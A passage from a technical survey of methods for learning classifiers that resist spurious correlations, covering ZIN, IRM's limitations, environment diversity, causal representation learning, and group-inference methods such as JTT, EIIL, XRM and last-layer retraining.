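- **Z adds nothing about the label once the causal features are known.** For every ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v).
- **Z exposes every spurious feature.** For each spurious feature X_s^k there is some ρ for which H(Y | X_s^k) − H(Y | X_s^k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, with C > 0.

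Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary. If Z does add information about the label, the causal features are penalized too, and another set can score better. If a spurious feature looks stable in every division, adding it incurs no penalty and improves prediction. The proofs assume a sufficiently flexible classifier and features that each contribute some unique information. They also assume that a spurious feature's penalty doesn't vanish when other features join it, an assumption that fails if the causal features predict the label perfectly. The guarantee covers choosing from a list of ready-made features and, in an extension, linear combinations of them, but not a network that learns its features from pixels.

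One simulation breaks the conditions one at a time. The examples lie on a map, and the spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other. The causal feature matches the label 80% of the time everywhere.

| Input to ρ | Condition broken | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both map coordinates | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate that matters | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
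| Only the other coordinate | Z exposes every spurious feature | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The features X | Z adds nothing about the label | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| X and the label Y | Z adds nothing about the label | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With the useless coordinate, ZIN does about as well as ERM, which scored 16.6% in the worst case on the same data. With X and Y as input, it does about as well as EIIL, at 58.7%.

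The similarity to EIIL arises because EIIL gives every training example its own free weight, which can encode the label. A classifier fitted to an environment that contains only one class is always right, whatever features it uses. The penalty then equals the entire remaining loss, and the exact objective becomes (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss, which favors every predictive feature, spurious or not. Lin and colleagues prove that free weights violate the condition that Z add no information about the label. Anyone learning a partition should therefore restrict what it can depend on.

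Choosing Z requires some knowledge of how the data arose. The time of day is a reasonable candidate because it changes the light in a photograph but not the species. A birdwatcher's caption is ruled out because it is an effect of the label. Anything that directly causes the label is also ruled out.

### How well ZIN does

In the simulations where the spurious feature's agreement with the label dropped from 99.9% to 70% halfway through a period, ZIN had only the time of each example as extra information. Its worst-environment accuracy was 75.4% with the weaker causal feature and 85.4% with the stronger one, far above EIIL's in both cases. IRM, which was given the true halves as environments, reached 75.7% and 85.5%. When the agreement dropped only to 90%, ZIN and IRM both fell to about 65% with the weaker causal feature.

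Lin and colleagues also predicted house prices, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on houses built in the next fifty years. With the year of construction as Z, ZIN's mean squared error was 0.334, compared with 0.476 for ERM and 0.446 for IRM with decades as environments. They had normalized prices within each year, which makes it more plausible that the year adds no information about the label. EIIL performed slightly worse when it was given the year as well.

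On CelebA, where the label is smiling and the spurious feature is gender, the auxiliary variables were other annotations of the same faces. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ERM's, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. IRM with the gender labels still did better. However, one of the seven annotations is high cheekbones, which may well be an effect of the label, since a smile lifts the cheeks.

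On the satellite data, ZIN did worse when Z was poorly chosen. It reached 66.1% on Africa with latitude and longitude as Z, but 62.5% with climate variables, less than EIIL reached without any auxiliary variable. Lin and colleagues explain that the climate variables did worse because climate itself helps predict the type of land cover.

### How different known environments have to be

Sometimes the environments are known, for instance because each hospital supplied its own data. Zhou and colleagues study this case with d features that divide into a k-dimensional causal part and a (d − k)-dimensional spurious part. The exact form of their separation parameter γ is

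$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_j\big(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(x)-\min_e \mu_{e,j}(x)\big)^2\Big]}$$

where μ_{e,j}(x) is the average of spurious feature j in environment e among examples whose causal features equal x. For each x, one finds the spurious feature whose average differs most between environments, and γ is the root mean square of that difference.

Most of their results concern a linear model in which the spurious features equal μ^{(e)}Y plus noise, and only the vector μ^{(e)} differs between environments. If μ^{(e)} is the same in every environment, all environments have the same distribution of inputs and labels, so knowing the environment gives no information about either. Every set of features then passes a test for invariance, however many examples one collects.

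γ reflects only the feature that varies most between environments, so a large γ is not enough. Suppose the background varies a lot between countries, but bird photographs are sharper than bear photographs by the same amount everywhere. A method that looks for stable features will then keep sharpness, even though it is spurious. Except in degenerate cases where effects cancel exactly, separation is possible if the differences between the vectors μ^{(e)} span all d − k spurious directions. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, because |E| environments give at most |E| − 1 independent differences. With 20 features, 4 of them causal, that is 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

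If in addition every spurious direction moves by an amount comparable to γ, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^{*}=C_0\,\frac{k(d-k)}{|E|\,\gamma^{2}}$$

When n is below half of n\*, every estimator has a substantial error in the worst case. When n is above twice n\*, some estimator has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 20 features, 4 causal ones and 17 environments, n\* is 64/(17 × 0.04) ≈ 94 times C₀ when γ is 0.2. Doubling γ to 0.4 cuts n\* to a quarter of that, or 23.5 times C₀. The constant C₀ depends on the noise and the correlations among features, so the formula is more useful for comparing plans than for choosing a sample size.

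The total number of examples needed, n\* times |E|, depends on γ but not on the number of environments. Once the environments expose every spurious direction, adding more that differ to the same degree only divides the same total among more environments. Finding environments that differ more reduces the total.

### What goes wrong with IRM

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* derives the same required number of environments by analysing IRM itself. In its linear model, with infinite data from each environment, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and otherwise relies on spurious features.

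Suppose, for example, that greenness and brightness are both spurious features. In one country, cow pictures are greener than camel pictures by 1 unit and brighter by 2, and in another the differences are 2 and 1. All four measurements have the same independent noise. Greenness plus brightness then differs by 3 in both countries, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint without using the animal. If the sum predicts the label better than the animal's shape does, IRM selects it. Adding a third country where both differences are 1 would rule out the sum, which differs by only 2 there, and no other combination of greenness and brightness would be stable across all three.

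For non-linear models, the paper constructs a predictor that nearly minimizes IRM's penalized objective and almost matches the right predictor on the training distribution. But in environments far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every example. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that this construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the model can memorize them.

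Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which adding more environments doesn't fix. It affects the version of IRM with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approximates. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The label is 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

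| | ERM | Full IRM | IRM with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when shape and colour both suggest 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when only shape suggests 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in the two training environments | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear version depends on colour even more than ERM does. Its constraint requires only that scaling the predictions up or down would not lower the loss in any environment. A model can meet it by adjusting two numbers, its confidence when the cues agree and its confidence when they conflict. For fixed values of these numbers, the gradient that must be zero is a linear function of how often colour agrees with the label. If it is zero at 80% and 75%, it is zero at every other rate, including the 10% of the test environment, so even infinitely many environments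 of this kind would not rule out the solution. The dependence on colour harms confidence but not accuracy here, because all three predictors take their sign from the shape and so give the same answers.

Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is fragile in finite samples, where a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant.

### When the data suffice but the search is too slow

Even with enough data and informative environments, finding the causal features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct hard cases from a search problem in which a few of many measurements combine into one hidden direction that predicts the label. They assume that a computer can generate samples of this problem quickly but can't find the direction in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. They then add a spurious measurement equal to μ^{(e)}Y plus noise,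 with a different μ^{(e)} in each of two or more environments.

An exhaustive search scores every candidate direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its covariance with the label changes between environments. It finds the causal direction from a polynomial number of samples but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for finding the causal direction would also solve the original search problem, which is assumed to have no fast algorithm.

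The result depends on that assumption, which Zhou and colleagues don't derive from any established conjecture. They mention the planted clique problem, in which one looks for a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph, only as motivation. They also show that a simple linear version of the search problem is easy, since the sample covariances reveal the direction. Their construction is hard because finding the predictive direction takes so long, and this would be just as difficult without any spurious feature. The spurious measurement itself is easy to identify, since its covariance with the label changes visibly between environments. Zhou and colleagues think that the image benchmarks Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST roughly satisfy a condition under which fast methods work.

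### Measuring diversity before training

In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them causal, and 4 environments, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features found from 20%, the level expected from picking four at random, to 100%. In another comparison, using ten times as many samples increased that share from 70% to 100%. Four environments are far fewer than the 17 the theory requires, but the algorithms only had to choose among separate features, which is easier than finding an arbitrary subspace.

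The results on image benchmarks are harder to interpret:

| Dataset | Change from low to high diversity | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | γ from 0 to 0.8 | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% |
| CelebA | Spurious bias from 0.9 to 0 | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| Waterbirds | Spurious bias from 0.9 to 0 | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the shared spurious correlation is gone, which would help any method, and IRM's lead over ERM shrinks on both datasets. On Colored MNIST, IRM leads by 8 points when γ is 0.8, but it also leads by 7 points when γ is zero and the environments provide no useful information, so those 7 points must have another cause.

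Zhou and colleagues offer a way to estimate how diverse the environments are that takes little compute. They train an ordinary model and take the features from its second-to-last layer. For each feature, they compute the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the smallest from the largest. The diversity estimate is the median of these ranges. If it is small, they recommend looking for more varied environments before collecting more images. In their experiments, the estimate rose from 0.12 to 0.45 on Colored MNIST and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds as worst-group accuracy improved.

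They call the procedure a heuristic and give no cut-off for "small". Sampling noise inflates the estimate. A correlation computed from 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.1, so with four identical environments of that size the range would average about 0.2. Recomputing the estimate with shuffled environment labels shows how much of it is noise. Because the estimate is a median across the network's features, a background that affects only a tenth of them will hardly change it. The check should come before invariant training because IRM suppresses the features that vary between environments. During one IRM run on Colored MNIST, the estimate fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while test accuracy rose from 89.0% to 94.8%.

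### Invariant features need not be causal

These methods use environments only to learn which features are stably related to the label, and an effect of the label can be as stable as a cause. In the model of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the label generates even the invariant features. The paper notes that the arrow between the label and those features could equally well point the other way, because the data would look the same.

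Suppose 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. In two hospitals where half the patients are ill, 90% of those with the symptom are ill. IRM would keep the symptom as a predictor, which is right for diagnosis in similar hospitals, but suppressing the symptom wouldn't cure anyone. The 90% figure also stays the same across hospitals only if the illness is equally common in each. In a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, only half of those with the symptom are ill.

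Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that stable features match causal mechanisms when environments differ through many interventions and the causal structure is roughly modular. Their argument is conceptual, but the formal results also rely on interventions.

### Interventions and paired images

*Causal representation learning* aims to recover the hidden factors behind the data and to find which factors cause which. The strongest guarantees come from interventions, as when a biologist switches off several genes at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, assume that the observations are a linear mixture of d hidden factors and that each environment holds some of the factors constant, though nobody has to know which ones. A constant factor contributes no variance, so its direction disappears from the covariance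 matrix of that environment. Lee and colleagues compare the directions that remain in different environments to work out which factors each intervention held constant, and then isolate every factor.

For any two factors, some environment has to hold the first constant but not the second, and another has to do the reverse. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, d, whereas intervening on one factor at a time would require a number proportional to d. Six environments are enough for 20 factors, because there are 20 ways to choose three environments out of six, so each factor can be held constant in a different set of three. The method also needs an environment without interventions, observed at two noise levels whose ratio differs from factor to factor.

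Lee and colleagues go beyond earlier identifiability results by bounding the error in finite samples. If the mixture is reasonably well-conditioned, the error in the estimated mixing matrix, divided by √d, is at most of order √(r log(pn)/n). Here p is the number of observed variables, n the total sample size and r the largest number of factors left free in any environment. The causal graph is correct with high probability if its weakest arrow is stronger than about √(d² log(pn)/n). These bounds don't apply to an image classifier, because a photograph is not a linear mixture of a bird and a background, and Lee and colleagues' model has no class label.

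Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, distinguish recovering every factor separately from recovering blocks of factors. A classifier needs only the second, because separating the causal block from the spurious one is enough to remove a spurious feature. Pairs of related images can help. If two photographs show the same bird against different backgrounds, training can require one block of the network's representation to be the same for both. In experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues found that how much such constraints helped depended strongly on the training task, such as reconstructing the image or filling in masked parts.

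| Extra information | What it can identify | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place or metadata (ZIN) | The causal features in a given list | The variable adds nothing about the label beyond the causal features, and exposes every spurious one |
| A free weight for each example | Nothing guaranteed | No condition on the data helps, because the weights can encode the label |
| Known environments with identical spurious shifts | Nothing | More data does not help |
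| Known environments that expose every spurious direction | The invariant features, which may include effects of the label | In the linear model, at least d − k + 1 environments |
| Pairs of images that differ only in the background | The block of factors that the two images share | The pairs really do share the causal features, and the model meets further assumptions |
| Interventions on unknown sets of factors | Every factor, up to order and scale, and the causal graph | Linear mixing, and interventions that tell every two factors apart |

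## Grouping training examples without group labels

Without recorded environments or a suitable auxiliary variable, one can still try to reconstruct the missing groups from how a network learns. Most methods first train a model that is expected to rely on the spurious feature. If it does, its mistakes will mostly be *conflicting* images, whose background suggests the wrong class, such as waterbirds on land. It will classify most *aligned* images correctly, because their background suggests the right class. The training data cannot confirm that the model relies on the spurious feature rather than the causal one, so users of these methods have to check that assumption.

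### Grouping by error

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, found that a spurious correlation does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the causal one. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour reached 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as well as the colour predicted the digit. When the network was learning to recognise digits, its training loss on aligned images quickly fell to near zero, while its loss on conflicting images rose at first and came down only later. When the task was to name the colour, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

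Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is the generalized cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. The gradient of this loss is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and an image with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies well, which reinforces its early preference for the easy feature.

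The second network is the one to deploy. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each image has the weight

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \mathrm{CE}_{\text{main}}}$$

If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 and the main network gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.81. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04. With 99.5% of the digits aligned, LfF raised accuracy on balanced data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

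Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, simplified the idea. Their method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model for T epochs.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies in an *error set* E.
3. Train the final model on data in which each image in E appears λ times per epoch and every other image once.

T has to be small enough that the first model does not memorise the exceptions, since a model that fits every training image leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and worst-group accuracy was lower with fewer or more. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ using group-labelled validation data, so JTT's scores still depend on group labels.

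The Waterbirds error set contained 87.5% of the worst group, but that group made up only 19.1% of the set. Waterbirds on water were also over-represented, by a factor of 2.4, even though their background fits the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the set for another from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter more than the individual images.

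LfF and JTT both assume that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. One can check this by looking at a random sample of JTT's error set, or of the images with the highest LfF weights. The assumption is doubtful if most of the sampled images have ordinary backgrounds but are blurred, badly cropped or from a rare class.

### An error set with label noise

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, and 950 of them show the bird on its usual background. If the first model predicts the class from the background alone, it gets those 950 right, and the error set consists of exactly the 50 images whose background conflicts with the class.

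Now suppose that annotators gave 10% of the images the wrong label. Of the 950 aligned images, 95 are mislabelled, and all 95 enter the error set because the model's prediction disagrees with the wrong label. Of the 50 conflicting images, 5 have a wrong label that matches the background, so they drop out of the error set. The error set grows to 140 images, of which 95 are mislabelled and 45 are the correctly labelled conflicting images we wanted.

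| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images in the error set | Correctly labelled conflicting images | Share that is conflicting | λ above which wrong labels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% | none |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 72% | 49 |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 32% | 9 |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% | 4 |

The last column shows when upweighting backfires. At 10% noise, there are nine correctly labelled images on the usual background for each mislabelled one. The correct ones count once and the mislabelled ones λ times, so the wrong labels have more total weight once λ exceeds 9. A final model that fits these weighted data as well as possible will call a waterbird on water a landbird. It will still classify waterbirds on land correctly, so it predicts the opposite of what the background suggests. A safer choice is to give the error set the same total weight as all the other images. Here λ would be about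 6, and it stays below the value at which the wrong labels dominate as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

At 5% label noise, half of the error set would be mislabelled, because conflicting images also make up 5% of the data. Mislabelled images outnumber conflicting ones whenever the noise rate exceeds the share of conflicting images, so finding a rarer group requires cleaner labels.

A first model that does not always follow the background has the same effect. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the conflicting share of the error set when a fraction ρ of the images is aligned and the model departs from the background at a rate ε:

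$$P(\text{conflicting} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the share is 72%, the same as with 2% label noise. When both problems occur, their rates roughly add.

Training dynamics don't easily separate conflicting images from mislabelled ones either. Nam and colleagues compare conflicting images to images with random labels, because networks learn both late. A person can usually tell the two kinds apart at a glance, so the mislabelled images in the error set are worth correcting or discarding before training the final model.

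Label noise can sometimes help, though. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, Seo, Lee and Han (2022) added it when training a hair-colour classifier on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.9%. They drew new noise for every batch, so no image had a permanently wrong label, and they did not use an error set.

### Environment inference

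EIIL obtains its partition by optimization. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, begin with a reference model Φ̃, normally trained by ERM, and keep it fixed. They then give each example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjust these probabilities to make IRMv1's gradient penalty as large as possible:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e} \Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

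Finally they fix the partition and train a new model on it with IRM or group DRO.

For a two-class model with a single output and the usual logistic loss, one can work out the best partition by hand. Scaling up the reference model's output lowers the loss on examples it classifies correctly and raises it on the others, so the gradient with respect to that scale is negative for the first group and positive for the second. Gradients of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds everything the reference model gets right and the other holds everything it gets wrong. In this case EIIL's second environment is JTT's error set, and with 10% label noise in the bird example, two thirds of it would be mislabelled.

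Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether the label agrees with that feature violates invariance as much as possible. If the model relies on a mixture of features, as it did on Waterbirds, the split may still help, but the guarantee no longer applies. A nearly empty environment is a sign that the reference model has fitted almost the whole training set. If each environment contains mainly one class, the split has followed the labels rather than the background. Neither check would have caught EIIL's failure on MCOLOR, where the reference model relied on the causal feature.

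### Clustering in feature space

Sohoni and colleagues proposed GEORGE in 2020. As Garg and colleagues describe it, the method trains an ordinary model, clusters the images by the model's internal representations of them to estimate subclasses, and then trains a robust model with the clusters as groups. Unlike methods that find groups from errors, GEORGE doesn't require the first model to misclassify the minority, but the minority must form separate clusters.

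How well GEORGE works seems to depend a lot on the data. In the results that Garg and colleagues collected, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 76.4% on digits in five colours, close to the 78.5% that group DRO reached with true group labels. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO reached 89.3%. Clusters of faces could just as well follow pose or lighting as gender. Viewing a few images from each cluster side by side should show whether the clusters differ in the suspected feature.

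### Cross-mistakes

A model's errors on its training set are informative only until it memorises the set. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by splitting the training set randomly in half, training one of two twin networks on each half, and judging each image with the network that did not train on it.

Ordinary twins would not separate the groups well, because an ordinary Waterbirds model still classifies roughly half of the minority correctly. XRM therefore makes the twins more biased as they train. At every step, each image's label may change to the class predicted by the twin that did not train on it. If that twin's confidence in its prediction is p and there are C classes, the probability of this happening is

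$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\cdot\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes, the probability of switching a label is 0.8 when a twin's confidence is 0.9 and zero when it is 0.5. If one twin classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with high confidence, the other will probably train on it as a landbird. After training, XRM compares the twins' predictions with the original labels and puts an image in the "mistake" environment if either twin misclassifies it. XRM also uses the number of labels that differ from the originals at the end of training to choose the twins' settings, so it needs neither early stopping nor group-labelled validation data.

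In experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, group DRO trained on these environments reached an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on four standard datasets, compared with 80.6% using human group labels. JTT without group-labelled validation data averaged 58.9%. Without such data, EIIL reached 64.5% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CelebA, while the ERM baseline reached 66.4% and 54.3%. XRM took about ten minutes on Waterbirds, while a method that learns its split adversarially took 20 hours.

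XRM assumes that the causal feature is the harder one to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST:

| Causal feature | Stronger predictor in the training data | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% |

XRM helps in both cases where shape is causal and hurts in both cases where colour is causal, regardless of whether the causal feature is the stronger predictor. It is therefore a poor choice when the simple feature may be the causal one, as with traffic signs. When the twins change very few labels, XRM probably has little information for separating the examples into groups.

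Holding images out does not solve label noise. If a twin predicts the correct class for a mislabelled image it never trained on, the prediction counts as a mistake. Pezeshki and colleagues mention another method, CrossSplit, that treats confident mistakes on held-out images as a sign of a noisy label. The mistake environment is still useful for inspecting a dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs with no recorded environments, the planes that XRM classified well were in blue skies and the deer were on green landscapes, while the misclassified planes and deer were less typical.

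### Using the inferred groups

The simplest use is *reweighting*, which makes suspected minority images count more. It works with a single list of images and any training procedure. However, a network with enough capacity can eventually fit all the images whatever their weights, so reweighting usually needs early stopping or strong regularization. The list should also stay fixed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50 epochs.

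*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ R_g(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters and R_g(θ) for the average loss over the n_g images in group g. If waterbirds on land have an average loss of 1.2 and every other group is at 0.1, only waterbirds on land affect the objective until their loss is no longer the highest, so there is no need to choose a weight for them. But Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups.

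Group DRO also treats the labels in a contaminated group as correct. In the bird example with 10% label noise, suppose that it uses each class's share of the error set as a group. A model that can recognise both bird and background then does best by being only about 57% confident in the correct class when a bird is on its usual background. Any more confidence would increase the loss on the mislabelled images in the worst group.

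Pezeshki and colleagues compared several ways of using the same XRM groups on seven datasets. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.1% with group DRO, 75.4% with reweighting and 70.8% with subsampling, which discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. These results favor group DRO when every training image has an inferred group.

*Last-layer retraining* changes much less of the model. Its standard form, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes a trained network and replaces only its final linear layer. The new layer h minimizes a loss in which each group has equal weight, with an added penalty on large coefficients:

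$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i=g}\ell\big(h(\Phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\gamma\,\|h\|^2$$

Retraining only the last layer works when the network has already learned to recognise the bird but that layer relies too much on the background. Seo, Lee and Han found early evidence of this on CelebA. When they retrained only the last layer of a converged hair-colour classifier, balancing the classes but not the groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points. Retraining a linear layer is fast and needs only a small set of images with reliable group labels.

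The retraining images should be ones the network has not seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, retrained the last layer of the same Waterbirds network on two sets. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the training images and 92.5% with the validation images. On CelebA the gap was only 1.8 points, which they attribute to its smallest group having 1,387 training images, compared with 56 on Waterbirds. If there is no separate set, Nguyen splits the training data, using one part to learn the features and the other to train the classifier.

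Freezing the features also leaves the spurious feature in them. This matters if the aim is to remove information about gender, not only to improve accuracy. Updating the whole network doesn't guarantee removal either. Seo and colleagues estimated how much a hair-colour classifier's features reveal about gender once hair colour is known. Group DRO lowered this measure only from 0.435 to 0.409, while it raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 77.6%.

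### Newer methods and where results stand

Garg and colleagues build error-based grouping into the classifier. Their *neural classification tree* starts with one output per class. After a round of training, each output splits into an "easy" one for the images it classified correctly and a "hard" one for the rest, and training continues with these as the new targets. For a new image, the highest-scoring output gives both a class and an indication of whether the image is typical. No step, including the choice of when to stop splitting, uses group labels.

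Over five random seeds, the hard landbird output contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard blond output contained 73.3% of the blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. But on a digit task with one under-represented digit, worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, about the same as ERM's 93.9%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the minority's features are easy to learn, and that severe class imbalance can fill the hard outputs with images from an easy class that has too many examples.

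ProME measures how much closer each image's representation is to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. The half of the images with the smaller margins forms one environment, and the rest form the other. ProME then trains for invariance across the two environments. It retrains the last layer of several saved checkpoints using group-labelled validation images and keeps the checkpoint with the best result.

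Splitting at the median limits how well the low-margin half can isolate conflicting images. If 5% of the training images are conflicting, they can make up at most 10% of that half, even if the margins rank them perfectly. Still, Wang and colleagues report 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments. The average, 87.0%, is 3.1 points above that of the best earlier method with the same access to group labels.

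Their controlled comparison on Waterbirds suggests that the partition contributes little to this. They changed one part of the first stage at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer:

| First stage | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
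| Split by margin in a separate, frozen model | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The 12-point range shrinks to just over one point, with standard deviations of about one to two points. Removing the invariance penalty makes no clear difference once the last layer is retrained on group-labelled images. DFR, which doesn't infer environments, scored 92.9% on Waterbirds, 0.2 points below ProME. Last-layer retraining is therefore the better first choice for anyone who can label a modest validation set, and a more elaborate partition is worth using only if it improves on that.

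*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses estimates of the model's uncertainty instead of its errors. This could help when the first model makes few errors, but the model may be uncertain about an image because it is blurred or ambiguous rather than because its spurious feature conflicts with its label.

The following worst-group accuracies come from several papers with different training setups, so small differences mean little. Scores from before 2025 are included for historical context.

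| Method | Year | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 2020 | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| XRM with group DRO | 2023 | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| ExMap (clusters explanation heatmaps) | 2024 | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification tree | 2026 | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| LfF | 2020 | Validation, for tuning | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | 2020 | Validation, for tuning | 78.7% | 77.8% or 83.3% |
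| JTT | 2021 | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DFR | 2022 | Validation, for fitting | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | 2026 | Validation, for fitting | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | All training images | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On these two datasets, the best methods without group labels now perform nearly as well as group DRO with a group label for every training image. Both datasets suit these methods because the background and gender cues are easy to learn and there are enough minority images for evaluation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested harder conditions, with little data and very strong spurious correlations in both the training and validation sets. It compared group DRO and DFR using true group labels with the same methods using labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters explanation heatmaps. SpRAy struggled with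 complex features and severe imbalance, and the validation sets contained too few minority images to choose between settings reliably.

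## Marking spurious regions and attributes automatically

Grouping methods return lists of images, and someone still has to look through them to find what the suspected minority images have in common. Annotation can instead mark the spurious feature itself, as a region of the image (such as everything outside the bird's outline) or as a named attribute (such as "water background").

### Masks for the background

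Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Alignment*, start with an ordinarily trained network and teach it to ignore backgrounds by outlining the object in a small part of the training set. For each selected image, Segment Anything, a pretrained segmentation model, produces several masks that each cover one region. An algorithm suggests one, and a person accepts it or picks another. Blanking out everything outside the chosen mask leaves only the object.

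A second round of training then updates the feature extractor and keeps the final classifier fixed. The loss adds to the usual classification loss a term that pulls the features of the whole image towards the features that the original network computes for the bird alone. At test time the network takes whole images without masks.

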